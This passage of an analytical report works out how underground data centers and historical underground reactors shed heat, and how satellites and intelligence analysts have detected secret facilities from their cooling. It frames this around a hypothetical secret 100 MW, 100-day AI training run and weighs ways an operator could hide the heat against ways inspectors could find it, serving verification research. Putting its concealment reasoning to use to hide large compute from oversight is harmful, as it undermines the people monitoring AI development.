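In its application for a pollution permit, *Søknad om utslippstillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2025), Green Mountain asked the authorities to withhold technical details for commercial and national security reasons. When the regulator then asked about the cooling water, Follaug (2025) replied for the company in *Sak 2025/13475*, giving the load, the flow and the temperature difference. Only the temperature difference, 10 °C, is legible in the public copy of the letter.

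The permit revealed roughly what the company had withheld. Statsforvalteren i Rogaland's *Tillatelse til virksomhet etter forurensningsloven* (2026), issued by the county governor's office, allows at most 1,300 cubic metres of cooling water an hour, no more than 10 °C warmer than at the intake:

4.18 MJ/m³·K × 0.36 m³/s × 10 K ≈ 15 MW

This is a legal limit, not a measurement, but it is close to the published capacity. According to the permit, the emergency diesel generators also have a combined fuel input above 50 MW. At 40% efficiency they could supply at least 20 MW of electricity, which is plausible for a 15 MW site with some spare generators. The generators stand outside the mountain, each with its own chimney.

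With a 10 °C rise, the water returns to the fjord at about 18 °C. That is close to the surface temperature in late summer but more than 10 °C warmer than the surface in winter, so the discharge would be much easier to see in a thermal image in winter. It might not rise to the surface, though, because the deep water is probably saltier than the surface water.

Green Mountain says its warm water does no environmental harm. Statsforvalteren i Rogaland's *Vedtak om tillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2026), which explains the permit decision, finds no sign that the discharge has damaged the fjord. But it says the long-term effects are unknown, partly because Norway has not used temperature to classify coastal waters, and it orders a study. Although the site had been running for about 13 years by then, nobody seems to have surveyed the plume closely, so the lack of any documented effect is only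 weak evidence that the plume is faint.

### A lake inside a Pennsylvania mine

Iron Mountain, a records-storage company, runs a data center about 67 m down in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania. Iron Mountain's *Q4 2025 Supplemental Financial Information* lists 14.2 MW of leasable capacity at Boyers and some unnamed smaller sites combined at the end of 2025, of which customers had leased 81.4%, or 11.6 MW. The heat load at Boyers is probably below 11.6 MW, because that figure includes the smaller sites and customers rarely use all the power they lease.

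At Iron Mountain's underground data center, pumps lift water from an underground lake into heat exchangers, where it picks up the data center's heat before flowing back into the lake. This looks like the best example of a mine absorbing the heat of a data center inside it. Better Buildings Solution Center's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, a 2020 account supplied by the company, claims "an unlimited run time of cool water".

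That can't be right for the lake alone. The lake's area is 35 acres (14 hectares) in that account, but Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* gives 100 acres, and neither source gives a depth. If the smaller area is correct and the average depth is 3 m, the lake holds about 425,000 cubic metres, and 11.6 MW would warm it by 1 K every two days. A lake three times as large would take three times as long to warm by the same amount.

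An open-air lake of 14 hectares could lose about 5 MW more heat for every kelvin it warms, mostly by evaporation. An underground lake has no wind or open sky, and its moisture stays in the air above it unless ventilation removes it. The rock underneath can't make up for the lost cooling. After ten years of steady heating, 14 hectares of lake bed 10 K warmer than normal would absorb less than 0.2 MW.

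Yet according to the company's slides in the US Department of Energy's *From the Ground Up* (2026), the lake stays at about 57 °F (14 °C) all year. Either the actual load is far below 11.6 MW, or something else is removing the heat. Groundwater flowing through the mine could remove some of it, since the company describes the lake as a natural aquifer.

The company also added a cooling plant on the surface in 2018, five years after the system started. The 2020 account describes it as a backup and a way to save energy in winter. The slides explain it more bluntly, with the remark that "the lake has a cooling capacity!" Iron Mountain's *In the media* says that the company regularly monitors the lake's temperature, which would be a sensible precaution if the lake can overheat.

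### Sites with less published evidence

TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* lists Pionen, a former civil-defense bunker under Stockholm, among several underground sites but gives no loads. Press reports from Pionen's opening in 2008 commonly quoted a cooling capacity of about 1.5 MW. Its owner, the internet provider Bahnhof, has since sold some of the site's heat to the city's district heating network. That heat warms buildings and then escapes into the air.

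Intacture is a 5 MW data center in the San Romedio mine in the Italian Alps, where miners still extract dolomite. *Data Centre in a Mine Located in The Alps* (Madgula, 2025) describes dry rock at 12 °C, 100 m below the surface. Madgula expected the site to take its first customers in 2026. It is less clear how the site will get rid of its heat. The rock could not absorb 5 MW for long, because absorbing that much heat steadily for ten years would take about 1.3 square kilometres of wall, even if the wall could warm by 30 K.

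Tencent's data center in Guizhou, in southwest China, occupies tunnels in a hillside. The company has announced space for about 300,000 servers. If each used 300 watts, the planned total would produce roughly 90 MW of heat, but no metered load appears to be public. Press accounts describe cooling with outside air. If the air warmed by 15 K, removing 90 MW would require about 5,000 cubic metres of air per second.

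| Site | Load or capacity | Heat sink | Water flow | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | 80 MW of capacity in use | Fjord | 1.9 m³/s (calculated for a 10 K rise) | In at 8 °C |
| Green Mountain, Norway | 16.5 MW capacity, about 15 MW of heat permitted | Fjord | Up to 0.36 m³/s | In at 8 °C, out at up to 18 °C |
| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | Up to 11.6 MW leased | Mine lake and a surface plant | Not published | Lake at 14 °C |
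| Pionen, Stockholm | About 1.5 MW of cooling | Partly the city's heating network | Not published | Not published |
| Intacture, Italy | 5 MW planned | Not published | Not published | Rock at 12 °C |
| Tencent, Guizhou | Not published | Outside air | None known | Not published |

No data center above a few megawatts is confirmed to rely on rock alone for cooling. That agrees with the physics, but it doesn't prove that nobody could build one, and a successful secret site would not appear in the table. The owners of the listed sites wanted cheap, secure facilities that could run for decades, and they had no reason to make the heat hard to detect. Drilling thousands of boreholes would make no commercial sense beside a fjord. A government that needed to hide only one 100-day run might accept costs that no company would.

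### Why a cool mine is not enough

Advertisements for underground sites often stress that the mine is naturally cool. Intake water or air at 8 to 14 °C can cool computers without refrigeration, which saves electricity, and the temperature underground barely changes between summer and winter. But the rock's natural temperature is its temperature before the computers add any heat.

If an operator ran 5 MW of computers in a sealed hall 250 m long, 20 m wide and 20 m high, and only the air absorbed their heat, the air would warm by 20 K in about eight minutes. Even if the air could pass all its heat straight to the rock, the surface of the walls would warm by 20 K in about nine hours. The hall would keep getting hotter until the operator removed the heat or switched off the computers.

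Something similar happened more slowly in a network of caves in rural Missouri. HPAC's *Colossal Cave Network Needed Evaporative Cooling* reports that underground computers and data storage produced so much heat that the complex urgently needed cooling towers. The complex retrofitted evaporative coolers above ground. The article is a case study of a manufacturer's equipment, so it may exaggerate the urgency.

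In a "closed loop", the same water keeps circulating past the computers, so the site consumes little or no water, but the heat still leaves the site. Green Mountain's fresh water runs in a closed loop, for example, and its heat ends up in the fjord.

Ventilation can help cool a mine lake, but less than proponents suggest. Data Center Knowledge carried a proposal to let cold winter air fall into a mine through a borehole 4 or 5 feet wide, with a natural flow of 14 cubic metres per second and up to 94 with fans. On a freezing day, if the air warmed to 14 °C and picked up as much moisture as it could hold, the natural flow would remove about 0.5 MW. The higher flow would remove 3 or 4 MW, but would require air to move through the borehole at more than 50 metres per second, three times the speed in Kloof's exhaust shaft. The outlet would still release warm, humid air at the surface.

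### Data centers in the sea

An undersea data center is the most direct example of putting the heat into seawater. The Chinese company Hailanxin has placed sealed pods of computers in shallow water off Hainan Island. New Kerala's *China's Undersea AI Data Centers Heat Up South China Sea, Risk Ecology* (2026) reports that a standard pod has a power of 0.5 to 1 MW and that there are plans for 100 pods, which would total 50 to 100 MW.

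Hailanxin claims that the water warms by at most 2 °C at the outlet. This is plausible because a 1 MW pod needs only 0.12 cubic metres of water per second to stay within that limit. But the operator can lower the outlet temperature by pumping more water, and the pod still releases the same amount of heat. The figure therefore doesn't show how far the warmth spreads, and no independent measurement of warming around the pods appears to be public.

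In still water, a 1 MW pod would keep about 3 hectares of the sea surface 1 K warmer than normal, and a current would usually reduce that. Together, the 100 pods would put as much heat into the sea as the reference case produces. Spreading them out would make the warming fainter, but it would require more cables and send maintenance ships to more places.

### Proposals for much larger sites

Lefdal has the most credible plans for expansion, because its heat sink already works. DCD reports that the site has a second phase of 120 MW and that Lefdal hopes to add a third of 200 MW, for a total of 400 MW. Removing that much heat would take almost 10 cubic metres of seawater per second if the water warmed by 10 K. A deep fjord could supply this, although the site would also need more electricity and larger intake and outlet pipes.

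*Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026), an announcement from the company behind the Renaissance design, describes an underground site with up to 1,000 MW of computing equipment on 30 acres (12 hectares) that would run without grid electricity or municipal water. The announcement does not identify a heat sink, and its performance figures are design targets that nobody has tested in the field.

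At 1,000 MW, the site would produce about 8,000 watts of heat per square metre of land, more than a thousand times the heat density of the Swedish nuclear waste repository. If pipes could spread that heat evenly through a 100 m thick block of rock with the same footprint, the block would warm by 30 K in nine days.

Removing the heat by evaporation would take about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. Rain on a 30-acre site would supply about 1% of that in Virginia, where the company hopes to sign its first agreements in early 2027. The rest would have to come from wells or a river. Cooling with dry air that warms by 15 K would use no water, but it would take about 55,000 cubic metres of air per second, enough to need more than 80 exhaust shafts the size of Kloof's. Banks of outdoor fans could probably move that much air from a 30-acre site, but they would undercut the promise of fewer visible structures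 and less noise.

Solar panels covering all 30 acres would produce only about 25 MW in full sun. Other ways of generating the electricity on site would make the cooling problem worse: a fuel-burning plant with 50% efficiency would release another 1,000 MW of heat, and a nuclear plant would release about 2,000 MW. The design could work with its computers underground and a very large cooling system outside, but not as a self-contained site that leaves its heat in the ground.

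## How did underground nuclear reactors get rid of their heat?

Underground nuclear reactors are the closest precedent in scale for a large underground data center, because several of them produced tens to thousands of megawatts of heat inside rock for years. The largest known underground data center has 80 MW of capacity in use. The largest underground reactors each produced about 2,000 MW of heat, 20 times as much as the reference case. Their heat came from splitting uranium rather than from electricity, but their operators also had to get it out of the mountain.

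Underground nuclear reactors all used water or steam to get rid of their heat. The rock protected the reactors from bombs, or people nearby from an accident, but absorbed almost none of the heat.

| Reactor | Thermal load | In operation | Where the heat went | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, Norway | 20–25 MW | 1959–2018 | Steam to a paper mill | No |
| Lucens, Switzerland | 30 MW | 1968–1969 | River Broye | No |
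| Ågesta, Sweden | 65 MW at first | 1964–1974 | District heating | No |
| Chooz A, France | About 1,000 MW | 1967–1991 | River Meuse | No |
| Zheleznogorsk, first two reactors | About 2,000 MW each | 1958–1992 and 1961–1992 | River Yenisei | Yes |
| Zheleznogorsk, third reactor | About 2,000 MW | 1964–2010 | River Yenisei and city heating | Yes |
| Project 816, China | Not public | Never ran | River Wu (planned) | Yes |

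Chooz A, Lucens, Ågesta and the third reactor at Zheleznogorsk also turned part of their heat into electricity.

### Four European reactors in rock

The Halden reactor in southern Norway, used to test nuclear fuel, stood in a cavern under 30 to 60 m of rock. Three circuits carried its heat away. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, boiled around the fuel at about 240 °C. Its steam heated ordinary water in a second, closed circuit, and that water boiled clean water in a third to supply steam to the nearby Saugbrugs paper mill. At 20 MW, the steam flow was about 30 tonnes an hour. The separate circuits kept radioactivity inside the hill while letting nearly all the heat out.

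Lucens, an experimental power plant in western Switzerland, had both its reactor and its turbine underground. Carbon dioxide gas under pressure carried heat from the fuel to steam generators, and the steam drove a turbine that produced about 8 MW of electricity. The other 22 MW of heat went into cooling water from the Broye, a small river beside the site. If the Broye was carrying 5 cubic metres per second, the plant would have warmed it by about 1 K.

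In January 1969, corrosion blocked the flow of gas past some of the fuel at Lucens, and the fuel overheated and melted. The cavern kept most of the radioactivity in, as its designers had intended. Once the gas stopped flowing past that fuel, the cool rock a few metres away could not keep it from melting.

Ågesta, just south of Stockholm, was built to supply heat. In its early years it sent about 55 MW to the suburb of Farsta as hot water and turned about 10 MW into electricity. Chooz A, on the Meuse near the Belgian border, was a full-size power station with its reactor in one cavern, auxiliary equipment in another and its turbines outdoors. It generated about 300 MW of electricity and put roughly 740 MW of waste heat into the river, more than seven times the reference case. That would warm the whole river by 1.2 K at a flow of 150 cubic metres per second, and by about 6 K in a dry summer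 with a fifth of that flow. A plant like this may therefore have to reduce its output when the river is low.

China meant to do something similar in secret. Starting in 1967, soldiers dug more than 20 km of tunnels for Project 816, a plutonium plant in a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. The government canceled it in 1984, before a reactor ran, so the site is evidence only of what the planners intended. They chose a mountain beside the Wu, a river large enough to cool a big reactor.

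### Three reactors inside a Siberian mountain

Zheleznogorsk is the most important case because its reactors were secret, underground and very powerful. The Soviet government called the city Krasnoyarsk-26 and left it off maps. It lies on the east bank of the Yenisei River, about 50 km downstream of Krasnoyarsk. A 1992 working paper by Cochran and Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, describes the site. Stalin authorized a plutonium plant there in 1950, and more than 65,000 prisoners and 100,000 soldiers dug its tunnels and 3,500 rooms. The reactors are 200 to 250 m underground, and workers reached them by train through a 5 km tunnel. The rock was meant to protect the plant from air raids, and some tunnels widen in places to weaken the shock wave from a nuclear explosion.

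All three reactors had a graphite core with vertical fuel channels. Each channel held a stack of about 70 pieces of uranium, each small enough to fit in a pocket, and river water or recirculated water flowed through the narrow gap around them. According to Von Hippel and Bunn's *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors*, each piece gave off about 10 kilowatts. A whole rack in an ordinary data center gives off about as much heat.

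*Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) gives the best account of the cooling. The first reactor, AD, started on August 25, 1958, and the second, ADE-1, on July 20, 1961. Both used once-through cooling, with water from the Yenisei running directly past the fuel. The third, ADE-2, started in 1964 and had a closed circuit. The water that touched the fuel stayed inside the plant and passed its heat to a second loop. From 1965, ADE-2 also supplied electricity and heat to the underground plant and the city.

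The thermal power is an estimate. Cochran and colleagues assume about 2,000 MW for each reactor until March 1990, when the operators cut the power of AD and ADE-1 by 20%. Von Hippel and Bunn later gave a licensed power of 1,600 MW for ADE-2, which is consistent with a similar cut from 2,000 MW. An error of a few hundred megawatts would not change any conclusion here.

No other heat sink at the site could have replaced the river. By the conduction formula, the rock would need more than 500 square kilometres of tunnel wall to absorb 2,000 MW for ten years, even if the wall could warm by 30 K. Ventilation could not have removed the heat either. The system reportedly changed the air underground once every ten hours. If the tunnels and caverns held as much as 10 million cubic metres, the airflow would be about 280 cubic metres per second, enough to remove only 5 MW with the air warming by 15 K.

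The operators also had deep wells but used them for radioactive waste. According to Cochran and colleagues, the plant had injected 4 to 5 million cubic metres of liquid waste by the early 1990s, after about 25 years. The reference case would have to inject more than that in 100 days.

A reactor can let its cooling water get much hotter than a data center can, so it needs less water to remove the same amount of heat. A reactor giving off 2,000 MW of heat would need about 7 cubic metres of water per second if the water warmed by 70 K. Computers giving off the same heat would need 48 cubic metres per second if the water warmed by 10 K. The lower flow allows smaller pipes, but the hotter water makes a plume near the outlet that is easier for thermal sensors to detect.

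### The plume in the Yenisei

The Yenisei carries about 3,000 cubic metres per second on average near Krasnoyarsk. Fully mixed into that flow, 4,000 MW from the first two reactors would warm the river by

4,000 MW ÷ (4.18 MJ/m³·K × 3,000 m³/s) ≈ 0.3 K

and the waste heat from the third would bring the total to about 0.4 K. Few rivers could take 50 times the heat of the reference case and warm so little.

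Near the outlets, however, a civilian satellite could see the heat. Cochran and Norris combined two Landsat images, one taken on the night of September 5, 1989 and the other in the daytime on December 17. The combined image shows two warm streams entering the river. The upstream one came from AD and ADE-1, and the downstream one came from the second loop of ADE-2. That reactor's closed circuit kept most of the radioactivity out of the river, but its heat was still visible.

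These images show that 200 m of rock does not hide a reactor whose cooling water enters a river at one or two points. They are weaker evidence about a data center, because the upstream discharge carried about 40 times the heat of the reference case and the researchers already knew where to look.

Radioactivity measurements help check how the warm water mixed with the river. In 1990, before the first two reactors closed, Russian scientists surveyed the Yenisei downstream of the plant. They found the outlet 50 to 100 m from the right bank, 1 m below the surface. Within 20 km, the radiation dose rate had dropped by a factor of 150, mainly because of dilution. If dilution explained the whole drop, water that left the outlet 70 K warmer than the river would still have been about 0.5 K warmer at that point. The real figure may have been somewhat higher, because some short-lived isotopes had decayed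 on the way.

The survey also found more contamination on the right side of the river than on the left for about 250 km. That is plausible for a river roughly a kilometre wide, because the distance over which a river fully mixes grows with the square of its width. Heat from the same outlet would also have stayed on the right side, so a thermometer near the left bank could have missed it.

The scientists traced the contaminated water for more than 800 km using chromium-51, which loses half its radioactivity in 28 days. They found contaminated soil on the floodplain as far as 1,500 km downstream. Zinc-65 turned up in fish caught 700 km away. An investigator could not follow a data center's cooling water this way, because it would not be radioactive. A temperature rise of 0.3 K disappears among natural variations and leaves nothing in the mud. The pollution also ended once-through cooling at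 Zheleznogorsk, where the AD and ADE-1 reactors had to close in 1992 for breaking Russia's environmental law.

The effect on ice is harder to work out. At -10 °C, 4,000 MW could keep at most 12 to 20 square kilometres of water free of ice, or 12 to 20 km of a river a kilometre wide, and less in colder weather. Since 1967, a hydroelectric dam above Krasnoyarsk has released deep water that stays above freezing. This often keeps the Yenisei open for 100 km or more downstream, roughly to where the reactors are. An analyst looking at winter photographs from the 1970s could therefore have attributed the open water to the dam. Before 1967, the reactors would have been a much better explanation, because the river normally froze over there.

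### When the heat is useful

ADE-2's operators also used the city as a heat sink. Cochran and colleagues give the reactor's heating output as 350 gigacalories per hour, or about 407 MW, and its electrical output as 150 to 200 MW. At a thermal power of 2,000 MW, about 1,400 MW would still have gone into the Yenisei when the city was taking the full heating output. In summer, when people needed only hot water for washing, nearly all the heat that did not become electricity must have gone into the river.

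About 70,000 people lived in Zheleznogorsk, so at the same heat use per person, the reference case could heat a Siberian town of around 17,000. District heating is therefore a realistic sink for 100 MW in a cold climate, at least for a run that fits within one winter. Ågesta supplied more than half that much heat to one Swedish suburb. A paper mill like the one at Halden has the added advantage of needing steam all year.

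Data centers are less suited to heating a town than reactors are, because their cooling water is not hot enough to make steam. A heat pump might use about 33 MW of electricity to raise 100 MW of heat from 40 °C to the 80 °C that an older heating network needs, so the town would have to absorb 133 MW. New buildings with underfloor heating can use cooler water directly, but few towns have only such buildings.

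Using the waste heat to warm a town disguises it better than it may seem, because the heat escapes through thousands of walls and windows, and any town is warm in winter. But the town would also stop burning fuel, and in the reference case the heat would replace roughly 40,000 tonnes of good coal over 100 days. An inspector who could see the town's fuel deliveries might look for another heat source, and a large insulated pipe coming out of a hillside would suggest where it was.

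Customers also come to depend on the heat. Von Hippel and Bunn describe how Russia kept ADE-2 and two similar reactors near Tomsk running long after it had enough plutonium, mainly because about 250,000 people would otherwise have lacked adequate heat in winter. The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to close all three by 2000. Kudrik (2001), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported that Moscow would not let the agreement take effect until it found other sources of energy, and that ADE-2 was by then due to run until the end of 2006. It shut down in 2010. An operator who wanted to switch off a secret data center after 100 days would need a spare boiler plant ready, because a town left without heat would draw attention to the data center.

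### How the United States found the mountain

American intelligence found the site before its reactors produced any heat. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst who helped choose targets for U-2 spy planes, tells the story in *Mission to Birch Woods*. By 1948, the Soviet government had closed Krasnoyarsk to foreigners. In early 1951, a defector reported that trainloads of mining equipment had gone there from East Germany, and concluded that the new enterprise was a uranium mine. By 1952, the annual Soviet listings omitted every administrative center in the area. A German prisoner of war who had worked on the site then came home and passed on rumors of many kilometers of concrete-lined tunnels.

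The first pictures of the site came from a camera balloon that the United States had sent drifting across the Soviet Union and recovered from the Aleutian Islands in early 1957. They showed a new city and what looked like a huge mine. In May, officials made the site a top target for the U-2, but clouds hid the ground when a plane flew there in August. Lowenhaupt still had good reason to think the installation might be underground, although the AD reactor did not start until a year later.

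The Soviet government had therefore failed to hide the construction, though for a while it looked like mining. Analysts searching for a buried data center can likewise find a large excavation years before it is in use, but they may not be able to tell what it is for.

One early report does mention heat. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) summarizes a CIA interview with someone who had been at the plant in mid-1957. The source described an installation that was entirely underground, with "tremendous heat" rising from an elevator shaft and workers sweating heavily. Some people there were convinced, correctly, that it was an atomic plant, but the heat cannot have come from a reactor because none was running yet. It may have come from construction machinery or a boiler. An analyst who took the heat as proof of a working reactor would have misread the evidence and dated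 the reactor's start a year too early, despite being right that the plant was atomic.

AD's heat does not seem to have led US intelligence to identify the site quickly. The reactor had been warming the Yenisei for nearly three years when the US made an estimate of the Soviet nuclear program, apparently in 1961. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of that estimate, lists only two identified plutonium sites, one near Kyshtym in the Urals and the other near Tomsk. It adds that there might be more, but that the evidence was insufficient.

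That is less encouraging for a secret operator today than it sounds. In 1961, the United States had no satellites that could map surface temperatures in detail, and it had stopped flying U-2s over the Soviet Union the year before. Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 it had correctly identified every Soviet site that produced plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He credits the discovery of such large facilities mostly to overhead photographs. It is unclear whether warm water or missing ice in the Yenisei helped.

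Later photographs showed steam pipes running to the tunnel entrances and two power lines running to the underground area, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), a partly censored US report that uses the CIA's name for the site. ADE-2 had been heating the city since 1965, so some of those pipes may have been carrying heat out of the mountain rather than in, but a photograph would not show the direction. The uncensored text does not mention warm water, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the report covers the residential and industrial area, not the reactors.

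The CIA estimated the power of above-ground reactors near Tomsk from their cooling equipment, as Lowenhaupt recounts in *Somewhere in Siberia*. The underground reactors at Zheleznogorsk had no cooling towers beside them to count.

### Kurchatov's warning about steam

Soviet scientists had worried about visible heat since the start of their nuclear program. On November 14, 1945, Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran it, about where to put the first plutonium plant, now called Mayak. The plan was to build it at a remote spot near the Ufa River and cool it with towers. In the letter, which Bukharin quotes, Kurchatov warned that the water in the towers would be about 80 °C and produce a lot of steam, especially in winter, which would "compromise the concealment". He urged Beria to build the plant at Lake Kyzyltash instead,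 in the Urals, which had enough water to cool it without towers.

The main objection was that a lake would help enemy pilots navigate. Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape, so a single lake would not help them much. The government took his advice. Bukharin considers secrecy the main reason for the move.

Kurchatov was right about towers, but a cooling lake can steam too. In winter, water leaving a reactor at 80 °C steams wherever it meets cold air, until it has mixed with enough lake water. Using the lake produced less fog, which could pass for mist, and avoided the need for towers, which would have been easy to recognize from the air.

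The first reactor at Mayak had a design power of 100 MW, the same thermal load as the reference case. Lake Kyzyltash covers about 19 square kilometres. At a heat loss of 35 watts per square metre per kelvin, that load would have warmed the lake by only about 0.15 K on average. The lake was a good choice for a plant that size, at least away from the outlet. It was much less suitable as the plant grew, since each additional reactor of 2,000 MW would have warmed it by about 3 K.

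## How well has cooling revealed secret reactor operation?

Since the 1950s, analysts have tried to work out from a reactor's cooling whether it is running and how much heat it produces. Steam or open water in a frozen river can show that something is hot, but estimating a reactor's power is much harder because it requires knowing how much heat each part of the cooling system carries. Anyone estimating the size of a buried data center from its warm water would face the same problem.

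### Counting cooling towers at Tomsk-7

In September 1958, Soviet delegates at a conference in Geneva announced that they had opened an atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia" and showed a film about it. They said each of its six planned units would generate 100 MW of electricity at 22% efficiency. Lowenhaupt, the CIA analyst, thought the film showed Tomsk-7, a secret complex that a U-2 had photographed the year before.

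The U-2 photographs showed six cooling towers under construction for two reactors, so Lowenhaupt expected three towers per reactor. The most complete one was about the size of the towers at a coal-fired plant in the city of Tomsk, which each dissipated 200 to 220 MW of heat according to Soviet technical literature. With three such towers,

efficiency = 100 MW ÷ (100 MW + 3 × 200 MW) ≈ 14%

or 13% at 220 MW per tower. At the announced 22%, the unit would have had only about 355 MW of waste heat, which two towers could have handled.

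This calculation assumes that the towers matched those at the coal plant, that three of them ran near full capacity and that no heat left by another route. Even the number of towers was uncertain, as scientists who had seen the film reported from two to five. Lowenhaupt went to the last showing, counted four and assumed one was a spare. If all four had been working at full capacity, the efficiency would have been only 11%.

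A tower count gives a cooling system's capacity, which may exceed its load, so the CIA also looked at the turbines. Charles Reeves, who collected Soviet books on electric power, matched the turbines in the film to a model in a Soviet journal. Each used 298 tonnes of steam an hour, at about 108 °C, to generate 32 MW. A simple energy balance gives about 180 MW of waste heat per turbine, close to the capacity of one tower. Lowenhaupt gives the resulting efficiency as 14%, so the Soviet figure was almost certainly too high.

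The reactor's total power was still uncertain by more than a factor of two. The U-2 photographs showed a pipe that could carry hot water away from the reactor without returning it. If the water recirculated, the reactor would produce 700 MW, with 100 MW becoming electricity and 600 MW leaving through the towers. If the operators discharged the water, the reactor could run at 1,700 MW and make far more plutonium, while the towers still released 600 MW. Epoch AI's method of counting outdoor cooling units would similarly underestimate a data center's power if part of its heat went into a river or an aquifer.

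Later estimates fall between those two figures. *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) gives an average of about 1,200 MW for this reactor between 1958 and 1990, and 1,900 MW for a neighboring one. A US spy satellite photograph from September 1971 shows cooling towers for both, probably six for the first reactor and eight for the second. Assuming 200 to 220 MW per tower and adding 100 MW of electricity for each reactor gives about 1,300 to 1,400 MW for the first and 1,700 to 1,900 MW for the second. These results agree well with the averages, but the calculation assumes that all the towers were the same size, and the averages are themselves estimates.

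The CIA had not found Tomsk-7 by its heat. Lowenhaupt explains in *Mission to Birch Woods* that the best U-2 photographs covered a strip only five miles wide, so the pilot had to know where to fly. A German tailor, a former prisoner of war, had described 12,000 prisoners arriving in 1949 to build what the tailor's supervisor called an atomic plant. A fur hat from someone who had recently lived in Tomsk carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. Lowenhaupt concluded that the site was a uranium enrichment plant and aimed the flight at the place the tailor had described. The photographs showed an enrichment plant there, and also the reactors.

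### Tests with the first thermal satellites

Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, studied whether commercial satellites could help verify a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. They concluded that photographs with one-metre resolution would show vapor above large cooling towers, as a 1971 photograph of Tomsk-7 did. Thermal images could show warm water entering a lake or river. Zhang argues that a satellite passing every few days would be enough, because a reactor takes at least several weeks to make a useful concentration of plutonium. By the same reasoning, a satellite passing that often would also be enough for a 100-day training run.

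Zhang expresses each thermal sensor's detection limit as an area multiplied by a temperature difference, for a source inside one pixel. The limits are 7,000 to 14,000 m²·K for Landsat 5, 2,000 to 4,000 for Landsat 7 and 1,600 for ASTER, a Japanese-American instrument launched in 1999. A vent 10 m square and 20 K warmer than the ground comes to 2,000 m²·K, so ASTER might detect it but Landsat 5 would not. A 10 m wide strip of river warmed by 1.5 K falls below all three limits. These limits account only for the sensor. Zhang notes that a roof would have to warm by more than they imply to be detected reliably, because sunlight and wind also change its temperature.

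Real images from Landsat 5 provide mixed evidence. Some show gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. These plants resemble data centers more than reactors do, because they turn huge amounts of electricity into heat inside large buildings.

| Site | Heat | What Landsat 5 showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, four reactors | About 9,000 MW (calculated) | Warm water over more than 10 km² of cooling pond, gone after the 1986 accident |
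| Mayak reactors | Not given | Water up to 10 K warmer than the rest of the lake in 1987, and up to 15 K in 1993 |
| Portsmouth diffusion plant, Ohio | Up to about 2,000 MW | Roofs 11 to 22 K warmer than the surroundings |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, China | Up to 77 MW | No clear warming of the roof in 1989 |
| Brookhaven research reactor, New York | 60 MW | No convincing sign of heat while running |

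The two smallest loads are the closest to the reference case, and Landsat 5 detected neither. Brookhaven is the better test because the researchers knew from its operating history that the reactor was running. But the reactor used cooling towers, so the result doesn't show whether the satellite would have detected 60 MW in a pond. At Lanzhou, Zhang could not tell whether the plant was switched off or the roof was too small and cool to stand out. Zhang also considered India's Dhruva reactor, which discharges 100 MW of heat into Bombay's bay, alongside the heat from a neighboring 40 MW reactor. Zhang thought Landsat 7 and ASTER were "quite likely" to detect that plume, but had no image to test the prediction.

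The Chernobyl cooling pond is the clearest success. NASA's *Landsat 5 images of Chernobyl* compares the pond's temperature before and after the accident. However, the heat load was about 90 times that of the reference case, and observers already knew where the reactors were.

Water temperature is a poor guide to reactor power, even where the heat is obvious. At Mayak, the plume in the lake was warmer and larger in 1993 than in 1987, although the last of the plutonium reactors had closed in 1990. Other reactors at the site were still running. The 1987 image was also taken in August and the 1993 image in May, when the lake is colder and warm water stands out more.

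*Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) reports that one of the Portsmouth plant's three buildings was fully in use in February 1991, and its roof was 11 K warmer than the surrounding area. By March 1994, the operators had shut down 85 to 90% of the equipment inside, yet the roof was 18 K warmer than its surroundings. The main reason was probably wind, which Bernstein estimates had cooled the roofs by about 14 K in 1991.

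Comparing the building with its neighbors gave a more sensible result. The building was about 4 K cooler than its warmest neighbor in 1994, but less than 1 K cooler in 1991. Image processing could account for 2 K of the difference, so Bernstein didn't treat the partial shutdown as proven. There were also only about five clear images a year. Bernstein concluded that the method could help inspectors decide when to visit a large plant but could not replace them.

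### Yongbyon changes its cooling

The longest record of inferring secret reactor operation from cooling comes from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. It has two reactors of about the right size to compare with data centers. Analysts call the older one, which makes plutonium for weapons, the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output, but it produces about 20 to 25 MW of heat. In Google's fifth Omaha building, 100,000 H100-equivalents would produce about as much. The newer light-water reactor, cooled by ordinary water, has a design output of roughly 100 MW of heat, the same as the reference case.

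North Korea's small reactor started in 1986 with a cooling tower. Removing 20 MW of heat by evaporation would release about 8 kg of water vapor per second, so in cool weather the plume was an easy sign that the reactor was running. In June 2008, North Korea blew up the tower in front of television cameras as part of a disarmament deal. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea restarted the reactor in 2013, using water from the Kuryong River to cool it instead.

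The change removed the most visible signature and created new ones along the riverbank. Analysts now combine several signs, because each has other possible causes:

| Sign | What it suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Water flowing from an outlet | The pumps are running | A pump test, or cooling after a shutdown |
| Warm water or melted ice | Heat is leaving the site | Another heat source, or a reactor cooling down |
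| Steam from the turbine building | The steam system is hot | Testing or heating |
| A warm roof | The building is warm inside | Sunlight |

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. After one day, the decay heat is about 0.5% of the heat at full power, or 0.1 MW for the small reactor. That is too little to melt much ice, but the operators may keep the pumps running, and a photograph of flowing water doesn't show its temperature. A data center has no decay heat, so its heat output would drop almost immediately when the computers stopped.

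### Two reactors and their outlets

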